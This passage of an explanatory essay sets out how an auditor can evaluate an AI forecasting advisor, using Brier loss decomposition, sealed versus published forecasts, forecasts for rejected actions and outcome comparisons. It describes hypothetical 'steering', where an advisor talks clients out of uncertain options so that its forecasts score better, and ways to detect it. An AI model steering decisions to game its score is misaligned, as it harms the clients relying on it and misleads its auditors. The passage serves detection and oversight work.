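Detecting a small difference also takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 in average loss, the auditor would need about 1,600 sealed forecasts and 1,600 published ones if individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.2.

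### Finding where an improvement came from

When an advisor's score improves, the auditor can use the two terms of the Brier loss to see whether the advisor's errors have shrunk or the outcomes have become more predictable.

Smaller errors are usually more reassuring, but the auditor has to check whether the forecasts moved towards the outcomes or the outcomes moved towards the forecasts. Suppose events that the advisor gives a 90% chance have been happening 70% of the time, for an expected squared error of 0.25. If the advisor learns to say 70%, the expected squared error falls to 0.21. The gap between the forecast and the actual frequency also disappears if the advisor keeps saying 90% and the events start to happen 90% of the time. Even if the outcomes moved, the cause may be innocent, such as a change in the economy.

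A fall in the loss is harder to interpret when it comes from more predictable outcomes. Suppose an advisor forecasts which start-ups will survive for two years, and half of them do. At first it gives every company a 50% chance, for an average squared-error loss of 0.25. A later version gives half of the companies 90% and the others 10%, and they survive at exactly those rates, so the loss falls to 0.09. Calibration error was zero both times, so the whole improvement came from lower variance in outcomes among companies given the same forecast.

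The later version may have learned to recognise good companies, the new companies may have been easier to tell apart, or investors may have read the forecasts and funded only the companies given 90%. For each explanation, the next table shows what an auditor would find if it were the only one that was true. The rival is a forecaster that has learned nothing new and whose forecasts nobody reads.

| Explanation | Loss on published forecasts | Loss on sealed forecasts | Rival's loss on the published cases |
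|---|---|---|---|
| The advisor learned more | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| The companies were easier to tell apart | 0.09 | 0.09 | About 0.09 |
| Investors made the forecasts come true | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the advisor's forecasts are unrelated to which companies are better. When the forecasts are sealed so that investors don't see them, half of the companies given a 90% chance of survival survive, and so do half of those given 10%, which gives a loss of 0.41. The rival's score is the same as when the advisor learned more, so only the sealed forecasts distinguish the two cases.

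Real cases will usually combine skill and influence. An advisor might have some skill at choosing companies that looks greater because investors fund its favourites. The sealed loss would then fall between 0.09 and 0.41.

### Examining the forecasts for rejected actions

If the advisor gives a forecast for each possible action, the auditor also has to look at the actions the client rejected. The client's records won't show how those would have turned out, but another city or country may have tried them. Suppose the advisor gave a literacy programme a 20% chance of success, a ministry rejected it, and half of the comparable programmes elsewhere succeeded. The advisor may have talked the ministry out of a good option because its result was hard to predict. It is also possible that the other places chose the programme because it suited them, and that it would have been less likely to succeed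 in the ministry's country.

Honest errors can produce a similar pattern. Suppose two programmes each have a 50% chance of success, and the advisor's forecast for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the ministry always chooses the programme with the higher forecast, the average forecast will be about 56% for the chosen programme and 44% for the rejected one, even though each has a 50% chance. In this case, finding that the advisor underrated the rejected programmes by 6 points would not be evidence of steering.

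The advisor may also be worse at conditional forecasts, so a good score on ordinary questions is weak support for a forecast about an action that nobody took. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

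Steering should leave a more specific pattern than incompetence. An advisor that steers for a better Brier score underrates actions with uncertain results and favours actions with predictable results, even bad ones. The auditor can check for this by asking the advisor about the same actions again after the ministry has made an irreversible choice, giving it only the information available before that choice. If the forecasts for uncertain actions rise once they can no longer affect the decision, the auditor has reason to suspect steering, though differences in wording could also change a model's answers.

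A game allows a cleaner test, because the auditor can return to a saved position and try every action. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to study how well AI systems forecast the effects of a single change. The results could show whether an advisor can forecast such effects, but would be weaker evidence of how it would behave with a real ministry.

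### Judging the decisions by their results

Finally, the auditor asks whether people who used the advisor did better than they would have without it. The auditor can't infer this from accuracy alone, because people can do worse with accurate forecasts, as in the hospital examples, or better with inaccurate ones, as with the flood warnings.

Suppose the advisor gives 100 flood warnings, the government spends $1 million on river bank work after each one, and a flood costs $3 million. If the work lowers the risk from 80% to 20%, it prevents 60 floods and saves $180 million, for a net gain of $80 million. If the risk was 20% all along and the work changed nothing, the government loses $100 million, but the forecasting record is the same, with 20 floods after 100 warnings.

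The auditor needs a comparison to tell them apart. A randomised trial would provide the best one, as with the hospitals. Otherwise the auditor can compare towns that acted on a warning with similar towns that didn't, but those that acted may have been richer or in greater danger. A before-and-after comparison would make any advisor that arrived at the start of a run of dry years look better than it was.

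Good results don't prove that the probabilities were right. An advisor that said 80% when the risk was 60% could still have saved the towns, because the government might have reinforced the river banks after any alarming number. Bad results may be the fault of the officials who received the advice. De Neufville points out that decision makers can rarely decide what to do from a probability alone, because they also need to know why the event is likely and what would change it. The auditor should therefore read the explanations that came with the forecasts and the reasons officials gave for their decisions. If the advisor said that the river banks were the weak point and the government spent the money on sandbags, the floods that followed count against the government's decision more than against the forecast.
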